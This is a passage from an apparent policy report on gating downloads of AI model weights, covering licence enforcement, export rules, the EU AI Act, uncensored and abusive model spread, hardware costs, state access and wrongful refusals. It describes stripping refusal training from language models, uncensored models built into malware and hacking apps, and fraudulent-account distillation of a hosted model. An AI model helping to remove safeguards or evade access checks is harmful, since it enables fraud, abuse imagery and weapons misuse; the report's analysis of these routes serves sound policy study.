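Raising the penalty a hundredfold would bring the anonymous recipient's expected loss to only $2,500, because the developer would still probably never find them. A claim for breach of licence adds little deterrence for someone already risking prison for fraud. States are even harder to enforce a licence against, and researchers linked to China's military have used Llama despite its licence terms.

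Hosting sites may never have agreed to the gate's terms, but they are identifiable and have assets and staff who answer legal notices. That is why Meta could get GitHub to take down the LLaMA download script in 2023, whereas the torrent had no single host that Meta could notify.

That action targeted a host and its users, not the recipient who leaked the weights. UK Biobank provides a clearer example of enforcement against recipients. It banned the institutions involved in the sale of its data, though that data was medical records rather than model weights. Cutting off access is cheaper than suing, but it hurts an institution that needs next year's data much more than someone who has already downloaded the only model they wanted.

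### People who never agreed to the terms

A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, so someone who downloads an ungated copy from a stranger has promised the developer nothing. To act against that person, the developer needs a right it can enforce against anyone, most obviously copyright.

Copyright may not cover weights. It protects human creative work, but a training program sets the billions of numbers in a weights file automatically. A developer can argue that its staff made creative choices when they selected the data and designed the training, but an opponent can reply that those choices don't make the resulting numbers a creative work. If the opponent is right, a recipient who leaks the weights may still have broken a contract, but the developer has a much weaker claim against anyone who downloads the leaked copy.

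Takedown notices can work despite this doubt. Under American law, a hosting site that ignores a copyright notice risks losing its protection from liability for what users post, so it has a reason to remove the file before any court rules on the question. A host that is willing to contest the notice, or is in a country with different rules, can leave the copy online.

### When a gate keeps a model under export rules

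American export controls treat published material differently from restricted material, so a gate may change whether they apply to a model. The rule is in *§ 734.7 Published* of the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, as it stood on 13 August 2026. Apart from some encryption and firearms files, unclassified software or technology falls outside the export rules once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is one of the listed ways to do so.

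The text doesn't mention model weights. If they count as software or technology, weights that anyone can download under the MIT licence appear to qualify as published. Weights under terms like AlphaFold 3's, which forbid recipients to share them outside their organisation, appear not to qualify. Weights released through a form that approves everyone and allows redistribution are harder to classify, because a subscription open to any individual who wants it can also count as publication.

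A developer that falls under the rules needs an export licence only for some items, destinations and recipients. The rules still give the government a way to step in, but they can also give developers a perverse incentive to post their weights for everybody, since doing so may free them from having to consider foreign recipients.

The government used these powers against a hosted service in 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

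One of the powers Commerce cited concerns items that might reach foreign military intelligence. According to Mondaq, this power applies to items subject to the export rules. On that basis, Commerce could perhaps send a similar letter about gated weights, but not about weights that count as published. A developer that received such a letter could stop further downloads immediately, but could not easily limit them to Americans, because a form asking for the applicant's country would not establish nationality.

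These powers are also untested. Mondaq calls it novel to treat a model and access to it as export matters. Enforcement also varies with the government in power. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration was not enforcing controls on model exports introduced under President Biden.

Free-speech law could limit any attempt to make gates compulsory. The First Amendment restrains the government, so it doesn't stop a private developer from refusing an applicant, but it could apply to a law requiring developers to get a licence before they publish weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections in case they are.

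### User verification under the EU's AI Act

European law gives developers a reason to keep gates light. The AI Act excuses developers of some open-source general-purpose models from keeping technical documentation for regulators and companies that build on the models. If these developers are outside the EU, they also don't have to appoint a representative there. All of these developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

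Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on these models, a model counts as open source only if anyone interested can obtain, use, modify and redistribute it freely. Developers may still verify users as a reasonable safety or security measure, provided that they don't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. A gate alone therefore doesn't disqualify a developer from the exemption.

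Many common gate terms would disqualify a model from the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions. The Commission rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's licence for the first LLaMA would have failed because it barred commercial use. A gate open only to people with university email addresses would probably fail too, since it excludes most of the people who might be interested. Developers may, however, ban specific uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the ban is proportionate and based on objective criteria.

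The Commission also treats a requirement to hand over personal data as a form of payment, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. A developer could therefore keep the exemption if it only checks applicants' names against a list of known misusers, but could lose it if it also passes those names to its sales team.

The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). The exemption also doesn't cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, whatever their licence. Developers of these models must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the models safe and secure, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Choosing a stricter gate therefore can't lose them the open-source exemption, and these are the models whose misuse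 would matter most.

A developer can also use its terms to move legal duties onto another company. Suppose it releases a model outside the EU and clearly excludes distribution and use in the EU. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the Commission would normally treat that company as the model's provider, with the duties that follow. European businesses therefore have a strong reason to read the terms before downloading the weights.

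## How hobbyists and criminals get models

The four views disagree first about whether hobbyists and criminals need the developer's approval to get models. If they do, a stricter form or a more careful reviewer will stop more of them. Neither will stop them if someone else gets approval for them or if they use models that were never gated, because the developer is then checking other people.

Three research groups published measurements in 2026 of how altered and abusive models spread on public sites. The makers of these models mostly posted them openly from the start, so the measurements are better evidence of what happens after a model gets out than of how often gated models get out.

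### How altered language models multiply

Before releasing a language model, developers usually train it to refuse dangerous or abusive requests. Some hobbyists undo that training and post the result as an "uncensored" model. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a report by the security company 10a Labs, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) searched a large hosting site for such models posted between January 2024 and early March 2026. They used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 candidates, and it identified 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies, which are compressed to run on ordinary computers.

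That is an average of 2.4 copies for each original, but the number varies widely. One maker's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, more than nine each. Without that maker, the average would be about 1.9.

Original models and repackaged copies mostly come from different people. The researchers counted at least 1,055 makers and 1,011 repackagers, and only 24% of the makers also repackaged models. Most makers posted a single model. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts producing 52% of the copies. The largest of these accounts takes requests from the public. Another has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only a small share of them uncensored.

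Deleting an original therefore leaves its copies in place. But three accounts repackaged about half of the copies, so a host could remove that half by acting against them, at least until other people took over. After the researchers collected their data, the host removed one of the three accounts and its 936 copies. Garcia and colleagues write that copies of these models persist elsewhere, but don't count them.

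The other figures are rough too. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, and the researchers counted repositories, so a model posted in four formats counts four times.

In the report's collection of uncensored models and copies, 57% were of Western origin, and Meta's Llama made up 52% of the Western models whose base the researchers could identify. So roughly 30% of the collection descends from a family that Meta gates. Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone can download, accounts for about the same share. Meta's gate clearly didn't keep Llama away from people who wanted to strip out its safeguards, and others can download the stripped versions without ever seeing Meta's form. The gate can't have been much of an obstacle, though Llama might have been even more common in the collection without it.

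### Deleted by the host, still available

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a section of an anonymous message board where people ask for fake sexual images of others. They collected 80,366 posts from 41 days of archived discussions in early 2026 and used automated classifiers to identify 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos. Just under 56% of these showed people who were not celebrities.

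The researchers also followed links to models that users had shared. Of the 4,216 models they could reach, publishers described 1,451 as sexual, and 864 of those reproduced a particular person's likeness. Nearly all of the 1,451 were available through a single archive. The original hosts had deleted 63.0% of these archived models (about 900) at least once, yet people could still download them.

The 63% figure shows that deletion had failed for most of the models this community was using. It doesn't measure the chance that a deleted model survives, because Cui and colleagues counted only links that still worked and so missed any model that had vanished everywhere. If another 900 models had vanished, the survival rate would be 50%, and if 9,000 had, it would be 9%.

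Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) looked at a wider range of image models in *Monet*. They took 99 search terms from the rules of model-sharing sites, searched eight sites, and had GPT-5 use the descriptions to classify the models they found. They identified 23,947 models tailored to uses that at least one site bans or restricts. Two experts checked a sample of 500 and found that GPT-5 had classified 90% correctly.

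Of these models, 997 had been banned by their original host but were still available through an archive. They make up about 4% of the total and 11.99% of the 8,318 models listed on that archive. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the 11.99% as a share of all the models.

The 4% and 63% figures probably differ because the two groups counted different kinds of models. Wang and colleagues included many models for drawn pornography and copyrighted characters, which one site may ban and another allow. Only 935 of their models, about 4%, imitated real people. In the other study, more than half of the sexual models imitated real people, and hosts have more reason to delete those.

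Archives can also add models very quickly. The day after a large host announced stricter rules in April 2025, an archive added a large number of models from that host. The number of new models of this kind on the host barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. A small group of volunteers seems to preserve many of the models. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 archived files to 424 accounts.

All of this happened to models that were already public, with an average of about 8,800 recorded downloads each. The situation is very different for a model held by 300 named researchers, because no archive can preserve a file that nobody has posted. These studies don't show how likely one of those researchers is to post it.

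### One skilled person, many users

Most people on the message board posted a photograph or a name and asked someone else to make the image, rather than running a model themselves. Cui and colleagues found 16,876 requests, about three-quarters of them for pictures of people who were not celebrities. The requesters generally lacked the skill to make the images, and a gate on the weights would have made no difference to them.

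Far fewer people answered. Sixty-one users who posted under a name and had shared at least five items produced 4,981 items, or 20.66% of the total. One user produced 780. The true concentration is unknown because about 91% of posts were anonymous, and one person may have made many of them.

People who depend on someone else's help may not get it. The researchers could match an answer to only 22.6% of requests. They think the true share answered is higher, because their software compared faces and missed images where the face was unclear. Even so, many people who asked probably went without, unless they tried again or went somewhere easier.

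Hobbyists and criminals have much easier options than gated downloads. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the laws against sexual abuse images, cites an estimate that websites for making fake nudes get more than 40 million unique visitors a month. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the supply chain behind such services, in which a few companies release image and video models, skilled people modify them, and others build the results into apps that need no technical knowledge.

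Skilled people sometimes charge for this work. Wang and colleagues found 668 models, mostly of pornography and copyrighted characters, that led back to the same order form and a list of 914 completed commissions. Some sellers gate their own models, giving away a basic version and keeping the full one for paying subscribers. Like Meta, they have trouble keeping control of the gated version. Four developers filled their model descriptions with politically sensitive Chinese phrases, hoping that sites with strict moderation would automatically remove any stolen copy.

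The skills are also spreading. Seventeen of the 61 named users on the message board gave others practical advice on making images. Removing a language model's safeguards used to require some knowledge of how the model works inside, but a tool released in late 2025 does it with a single command. Before its release, makers posted about 89 original uncensored models a month. In the four and a half months afterwards, they posted about 338.

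The tool can't explain the whole increase. Makers used it for a little over half of the new models, and the rest, about 150 a month, still well exceeded the earlier total. But the tool made the work easier, and the number of makers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

A gate that stops a casual user today may therefore not stop him next month. Suppose a gate turns away 70% of casual misusers, as assumed in the earlier example of 1,000 misusers, and each month a fifth of those still without the capability find an adequate app or ready-made copy. After six months the gate still keeps out 18% of casual misusers, and after a year about 5%. The monthly rate is invented, but the traffic to these websites is hard to reconcile with Commey's assumption that opportunists have almost no other route.

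Kamachee and colleagues are more optimistic about friction in general, arguing that it meaningfully reduces harm even when it can't prevent all misuse. They want developers to filter sexual material out of the training data and add safeguards that are hard to remove. Unlike an access form, these measures stay with the model when people copy it.

Kamachee and colleagues' history of image models includes a case close to a light gate. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a licence, a user agreement and a filter that users could switch off. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that these were no substantial barrier to misuse. They found no evidence that people had used DALL-E 2, which OpenAI hosted, to make such images of particular individuals on a large scale. The comparison suggests that hosting prevents misuse better than terms of use do, but OpenAI had also filtered its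 training data, which may explain part of the difference.

Because a few people supply so many others, pursuing those suppliers may be more useful than screening everybody. England and Wales took this approach in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which made it an offence to create, possess or distribute programs intended for making sexual images of children. A gate could help the police a little, since Mai and colleagues note that contact details can provide a record of who obtained a model.

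### What criminals choose

Criminals usually have less reason than hobbyists to care which model they use. Someone running a romance scam needs fluent messages, which many models can write.

Garcia and colleagues also searched a code-sharing site for software built around uncensored models and found 1,643 applications. They classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning the developer designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that safeguards would otherwise block. The rest, including many general chatbots, could serve good or bad purposes.

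These are published programs rather than recorded crimes. The 1,643 programs had about 11,600 stars in total, which users give to projects they like, or an average of about seven each. Some of the malicious ones may never have had a serious user. One developer had published both a hacking assistant, with 201 stars, and a malware generator, with 25. Both ran on the same altered Mistral model, and the instructions and software around it made them malicious.

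The developers of these applications seem to have chosen models mainly for convenience. One family of uncensored models powers 30% of the applications, largely because a popular registry offers it by default. About 30 new applications appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 each month by late 2025. That growth began months before the surge in new uncensored models, while the registry was making models easier to install. Someone who picks a model because it installs with one command is unlikely to apply for access to another and wait several days, unless it can do something the first one can't.

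Public code, however, overrepresents downloadable models and amateurs, because a capable gang has no reason to publish its tools. It also misses criminals who use a hosted service under a false name, take over somebody else's account, or buy access from a reseller. These criminals don't need a copy of the weights, so download gates don't affect them.

People can use hosted services to make abusive images on a very large scale. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that people used xAI's Grok to make about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The message board yielded 24,105 items in 41 days. The two counts use different definitions, but gating downloads would not have prevented the Grok images, because people made them on a hosted service.

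Other hosts openly offer what mainstream services refuse. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 entries for the tailored image models they studied on two commercial services, though they couldn't tell how often customers used them. Another company commissioned an uncensored language model and sells access to it. At least one application that uses the company's service or model imitates WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals.

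Police cases confirm that organised groups exist, but they don't necessarily show which models those groups prefer. Kamachee and colleagues report that in early 2025 police made dozens of arrests connected to an international community of hundreds of people devoted to AI-generated sexual images of children. The number of arrests doesn't show whether any member would have had to pass a gate to download a model.

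This evidence is too patchy to give a percentage, but these criminals probably seldom wanted a gated model, because they could choose from finished services, permissive hosts and thousands of altered models. Llama is the main exception, but the people who altered it had already passed the gate, so others could use their versions without passing it themselves. Criminals would have a stronger reason to seek out a gated model if it were much better than any other at a lucrative task, such as breaking into companies. Few developers have offered a model like that as a gated download.

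### Hardware as a second screen

Someone who has the weights still needs a machine that can run them. To work at a useful speed, the machine has to keep the whole model in fast memory, so the minimum in bytes is

number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Developers often train models with 16 bits per parameter. Compressing a model to 4 bits per parameter cuts the memory its weights need to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality. The table gives the memory for the weights alone, and a working system needs more.

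| Parameters | At 16 bits each | At 4 bits each | A machine that can hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | A PC with a good graphics card |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | A small desktop with 64 GB of shared memory |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | A server with eight of the newest accelerators |

The bottom row is the size of Kimi K3, which Moonshot made available for anyone to download in July 2026. According to its Hugging Face model card, the weights already use 4 bits each, so Moonshot has already made the easiest reduction in size.

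K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of it consists of 896 parts, called experts, and it uses only 16 of them for each token (a short piece of text). This reduces the calculation to about 104 billion parameters per token. It doesn't reduce the memory needed in the same way, because the next token may need different experts, so all 896 have to be ready.

*老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026), a Chinese technology column, estimates that the 64 accelerators (specialised processors) Moonshot recommends for K3 cost more than 17 million yuan, or roughly $2.4 million, and draw nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than a normal home can supply. *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (爱范儿, 2026) calculates that just holding the files would take at least 25 Mac minis with 64 GB each, and that the connections between them would still be too slow for the model to run properly.

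The recommendation isn't a minimum, though. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of popular software for running models, explains how to run Kimi K3 on eight of the newest accelerators from Nvidia or AMD, although the model only just fits. The previous generation of Nvidia hardware needs 16. Six days before the weights came out, Hyperstack's *Kimi K3* (2026) had told customers that a single server with eight Nvidia processors would not be enough. A larger cluster can serve a company's many customers efficiently, but a criminal who wants the model for himself doesn't need that.

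Eight accelerators would cost about $300,000 at the column's price, not counting the rest of the server. Nearly all hobbyists would be unable to afford that, but the criminal gang in the earlier table of actors, which had between $50,000 and $1 million, could. Buying hardware takes money, while getting through a gate takes patience and an acceptable identity, so a gang that might be able to buy a server could still struggle to produce a university email address. A graduate student might have the address but be unable to afford the server.

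### Smaller versions and rented machines

Few people need the largest version of a model. Many people ran DeepSeek-R1 at home in 2025, and as 爱范儿 points out, most of them used the small distilled versions that DeepSeek had released alongside the full model. These had between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for the full model. A Mac mini could run a version with 7 or 14 billion.

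Moonshot released no small versions of K3, so its hardware requirements are a stronger barrier than DeepSeek's were. Other people can train smaller models on K3's answers, but a small model usually can't do everything the large one can.

Hobbyists already concentrate on models that ordinary people can run. About 41% of the uncensored models and copies that Garcia and colleagues found had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Memory also seems to affect which kinds of abusive material people make. Cui and colleagues note that a common image model needs 8 GB of graphics memory while a common video model needs 24 GB, and suggest this is one reason images are still more common. But videos already made up 34% of the items they collected, and much of one guide shared on the board was about cutting the time to make a clip on home hardware from 50 minutes to 5.

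Renting weakens the screen further, because the user pays by the hour instead of buying the machine. Assuming an accelerator rents for $8 an hour, eight cost $64 an hour, or about $3,100 for a full weekend. That is expensive for a hobby, but many hobbyists and any profitable gang could afford it. Hyperstack, which rents out such machines, has published a guide to deploying K3.

For most people, paying someone else to run the model is cheaper still. Moonshot charges $15 per million K3 output tokens, according to 快刀青衣. At that price, the $2.4 million for 64 accelerators would buy about 160 billion tokens. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* predicts that cloud providers and larger companies will be the first to offer K3 at scale, so customers should have several hosts to choose from.

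Renting a machine or using a host brings back some of the exposure that a download does not involve. A criminal can avoid that exposure with a stolen card or a careless provider, but he has to keep doing so for as long as he uses the model. Someone who runs a small model at home has to get the file only once.

A leak of gated weights should also do less damage when the model is very large. Far fewer volunteers could run and repair a gated model the size of K3 than ran and repaired LLaMA, so a leaked copy might stay awkward to use for longer. This would last only until someone with a server offered the model as a service or distilled it into a version that fits on a home computer.

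## What a gate means to a state

A government can easily afford a server that few hobbyists could. A gate is most likely to stop somewho needs that particular model, has no other source for it, can't give acceptable answers when requesting access, and knows nobody with a copy. A large state can usually avoid all four of these conditions.

Giving acceptable answers is the easiest requirement for a state to meet, because states run universities, hospitals and research institutes with real websites, email addresses and scientists. A state laboratory could fill in the AlphaFold 3 form truthfully without mentioning a military programme that also wants the weights. The delay of a few days for review makes no difference to an agency that plans a year ahead. An intelligence service could instead recruit somebody at an institution that already has the weights.

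### Stealing weights and applying for them

The standard ranking of attackers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report for which the American research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts. The ranking sorts operations into five tiers by the people, time and money behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting training methods, reprinted it unchanged.

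| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable all-round hacker | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates and industrial spies; also insiders, who have less money but more access |
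| 4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations |

The leading states can each run more than 100 fourth-tier operations a year.

RAND's report covers theft from a developer's own systems. It lists 38 methods, from exploiting outdated software to bribing staff and seizing a building by force, and describes the security a developer would need against each tier of attacker. Even at the lowest security level, the developer keeps sensitive data inside the company. At the second, it also stores the weights only on servers and monitors how many copies exist. At the third, it also reduces the number of people who can access the weights.

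A developer that offers a gated download gives a copy to every approved applicant and usually never inspects the recipient's security. RAND leaves public models out of its analysis because protecting particular copies of them has no value. Protecting a particular copy of a gated model also becomes less valuable with each approval.

The ranking therefore overstates what a state needs to get a gated model. A spy might have to get a job at a company to steal its weights, and RAND lists this among its 38 methods. An intelligence service can get gated weights by targeting the most careless or most easily bribed of several hundred recipients, or by sending in a form. One person with a few weeks and $10,000 could probably do either. RAND also warns against estimating the cost of a state's attack as if the state had to build everything from scratch, since agencies reuse their tools and can presumably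 reuse front organisations too.

States may be able to steal weights that nobody offers for download. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers had roughly finished RAND's second level and were working towards the third. If so, many fourth-tier operations could succeed against them, although nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft by the end of 2025.

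### A military chatbot built on Llama

People often cite one case as proof that licences and gates don't stop states. In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters that research institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Meta's Llama. Their main evidence was a June 2024 paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research body. The researchers had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model.

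Accounts differ on which version of Llama the researchers used. The Ghanaian Times' copy of the Reuters story, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, has "Llama 2 13B". The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* and SiliconANGLE's *Chinese researchers used Llama 13B to build chatbot optimized for military use* (2024) both use the name Llama 13B, which would normally mean the first version. GZERO Media names Llama 2 but gives the first version's release date.

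The version matters because Meta reviewed applicants one by one for the first LLaMA, which then leaked, but used a mass gate for Llama 2. Both official releases were gated. It is unclear from public accounts whether the researchers applied to Meta, truthfully or not, or used an ungated copy.

Neither the gate nor the licence kept Llama from researchers working for China's military, but the case doesn't show which part of the gate failed or whether the army ever used ChatBIT. Reuters wrote of "potential" military applications. Özcan and colleagues call the military use alleged, though they treat it as an example of how hard licence terms are to enforce.

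Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters that he didn't see how anyone could keep China out, because its best scientists collaborate too much with American ones (Profit, a Pakistani business magazine, carried his remarks). If he is right, ordinary collaboration between laboratories can also make a gate less effective.

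### 24,000 fraudulent accounts

Nobody has published a detailed account of a state applying for gated weights. The closest is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which concerns companies and a hosted model. Anthropic alleges that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, and improved their own models with the results. It attributes about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

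Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It says the developers got access through resellers, who spread requests over large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched data from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. But it did not publish the underlying records. It also competes with all three companies and supports export controls, which it says the episode justifies. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's claims as allegations, and none of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Anthropic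 offered no evidence that the Chinese government directed the campaigns.

If the account is broadly right, it weakens the case for identity checks. Most gates exist to let in universities and researchers. Anthropic says people who set up fraudulent accounts most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, and it has since tightened its verification of all three.

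A gate is in a worse position than Anthropic was, because an applicant needs only one approval to download the weights. If a reviewer catches 90% of false applications and judges each one independently, an organisation that sends 44 has a 99% chance of getting at least one approved. If the reviewer catches 99%, the organisation needs 459 applications for the same chance, which is under 2% of the number of accounts in Anthropic's allegation.

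Real reviewers might spot a batch of similar applications, and an institutional mailbox is harder to get than an ordinary account. Both would raise the number of applications needed. But a state with dozens of real universities doesn't have to invent many applicants.

### States and officials that a gate might stop

Most states have neither a developer like DeepSeek nor a large intelligence service, so a gate is more likely to keep them out. They may also gain the most from a strong model. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Such a programme might have laboratories and scientists but lack particular expertise. If it also had few contacts abroad, a gate that admitted only known foreign institutions could keep a model from it for some time.

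But a state that is weak in AI can still be very good at obtaining other people's files. RAND cites an old estimate that North Korea spent $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. Even the lower figure would pay for 40 operations at the top of the fourth tier's budget. A gate is a serious obstacle only to states that are weak both in AI and at obtaining files.

Fear of exposure might deter some bodies that could otherwise get through a gate. An institute under sanctions may not want to tell an American company which model it needs, and a university that applies on its behalf could lose access to later models if the developer found out. The ChatBIT researchers evidently didn't worry about this, since they named Llama in a published paper. A secret weapons programme would probably be more careful, but its safest course would be to find an ungated copy, which requires no form, so fear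 of exposure would deter it mainly when no such copy exists.

Officials who need lawful permission are the easiest to stop. In November 2024, the month the ChatBIT story spread, Meta changed its policy to let American government agencies use Llama, according to RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies. The change suggests that Meta expected those agencies to care about its terms. A procurement officer can't easily build a ministry's system on a model whose licence forbids it, and export rules can add legal penalties to those the developer imposes. Meta's terms therefore had more force for officials in Washington than for military researchers in Beijing, which is a rather perverse result for Meta.

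### When a state already has a substitute

A state that is refused a gated model loses, at most, the difference between that model and the best substitute it can get. If the substitute is just as good for the state's purpose, the state loses nothing.

For general language models, China is usually in this position, since its own developers make many of the strongest downloadable models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that progress depends less and less on raw computing power, because developers can improve a model's design and run it more efficiently. American chip controls seem to have limited the computing power available to Chinese companies, but DeepSeek still produced highly competitive models.

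Producing a substitute is expensive. DeepSeek said the computing for its V3 model's final training run cost $5.6 million, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this figure excludes earlier research, and that analysts estimate the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Most governments would never spend that much on a model, and they don't need to, because DeepSeek lets anyone download V3.

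Anthropic's allegations complicate the argument. If Chinese developers went to the lengths it alleges to learn from Claude, their own models can't have been good enough at the skills they wanted, mainly coding, tool use and multi-step tasks. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It also claims that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on this kind of extraction. If so, better account checks at American hosts might leave China with worse substitutes, but gates on downloads wouldn't, because Claude's weights weren't available to download.

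Even a state with an equally good model may want the gated one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. A state would need its own developers to study the weights and use what they learned in its next model. Without them, it could only run the gated model.

Whether a substitute is good enough also depends on the task. Commey gives the example of a model that can replace another for finding software flaws but not for breaking into a network by itself. Refusal probably sets states back most in hacking at present. Zhang recounts that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from public release because of its hacking abilities. Open models still trail the best hosted ones by about half a year on average, so a state refused a model like Mythos goes without some capabilities, perhaps for months. But developers offer these models only through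 their own servers or those of cloud companies, so a download gate plays no part in the refusal. If a developer did put one behind a download form, every major intelligence service would have a reason to apply.

Some scientific models also have no substitute, because they were trained on data that nobody else has. China has its own version of AlphaFold 3, made by ByteDance, but outsiders can't retrain the Stanford model built on 2.5 million patients' records. Few armies would have a use for the Stanford model. However, a model trained on restricted data about dangerous pathogens could be both hard to replace and useful for a weapon. A state refused that model would lose a great deal, so it would have a strong reason to find an applicant whom the developer would approve.

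## Whom gates refuse by mistake

Any check that stops some misusers will also stop some people who would have done no harm. A refusal is wrongful when a developer turns away one of these people while trying to prevent misuse. Developers also exclude some harmless users on purpose, as Google does when it keeps AlphaFold 3's weights from drug companies. These exclusions are also a drawback of the gate, though they aren't mistakes.

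### Affiliation and country as stand-ins for intent

Reviewers can't see what applicants intend, so they judge by things they can see, such as an employer or a country. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a model and 100 of them would misuse it. Suppose also that 30% of the harmless applicants and 50% of the misusers aren't affiliated with an institution. A reviewer who refuses everyone without an affiliation and admits everyone else lets in 50 misusers and stops the other 50, but also refuses 2,970 harmless people, or about 59 for each misuser stopped.

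These rates are invented, but the calculation works for any others. If *s* is the share of applicants who are misusers, *u* the share of harmless applicants without an institution and *m* the share of misusers without one, the number of wrongful refusals for each misuser stopped is

(*u* / *m*) · (1 − *s*) / *s*.

The number of harmless people the reviewer turns away for each misuser rises as misusers become rarer. If only one applicant in 1,000 is a misuser, that number is about 600.

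Nobody seems to have tested how reviewers of requests for model weights treat affiliation, but scientists who share data make a similar decision. In *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2025) sent emails from fictional PhD students to 11,840 authors who had promised to share their data on request. A student from Pakistan got replies to 9.6% of his requests when he claimed to be joining New York University, and to 7.6% when he named a university in Lahore. The two universities differ in both rank and location, so the result doesn't show which mattered.

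Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that scientists use affiliation as a shortcut for trustworthiness when sharing feels risky. When they asked for copies of paywalled papers, which are easy to send, the requesting student's name and country affected the reply rate, but his university didn't. In a similar experiment reported by the University of Copenhagen (2023), people with Chinese names got fewer replies, although the results didn't confirm the preregistered hypotheses.

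Having a language model review applications might not help. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor receiving requests for papers, data or a CV. In a pilot with one request at a time, every model approved every request, so a developer who used them as reviewers might screen out hardly anybody. When the models had to choose between two people, the three large models favoured applicants from poorer countries and the two small ones favoured applicants from the mostly rich Global North. The developer's choice of model could therefore affect which countries' applicants are refused.

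### Researchers and independent developers

People have complained about refusals since the first LLaMA. According to 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked*, industry researchers and well-known AI enthusiasts said in 2023 that Meta had declined their applications for no apparent reason. Meta's announced audience included industry research laboratories, though it may not have included the enthusiasts.

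Some later applicants had strong credentials. In *Access Automaticaly Rejected*, tulio-coppola describes working at a research laboratory run by MIT and IBM. Meta had approved this applicant for every earlier Llama model, then very quickly refused access to the next one. A developer at an American university, who started the thread *Request to download / access Llama 3.3 rejected*, was refused through both Meta's website and Hugging Face. The emails said the developer was not eligible for Llama 2, an older model.

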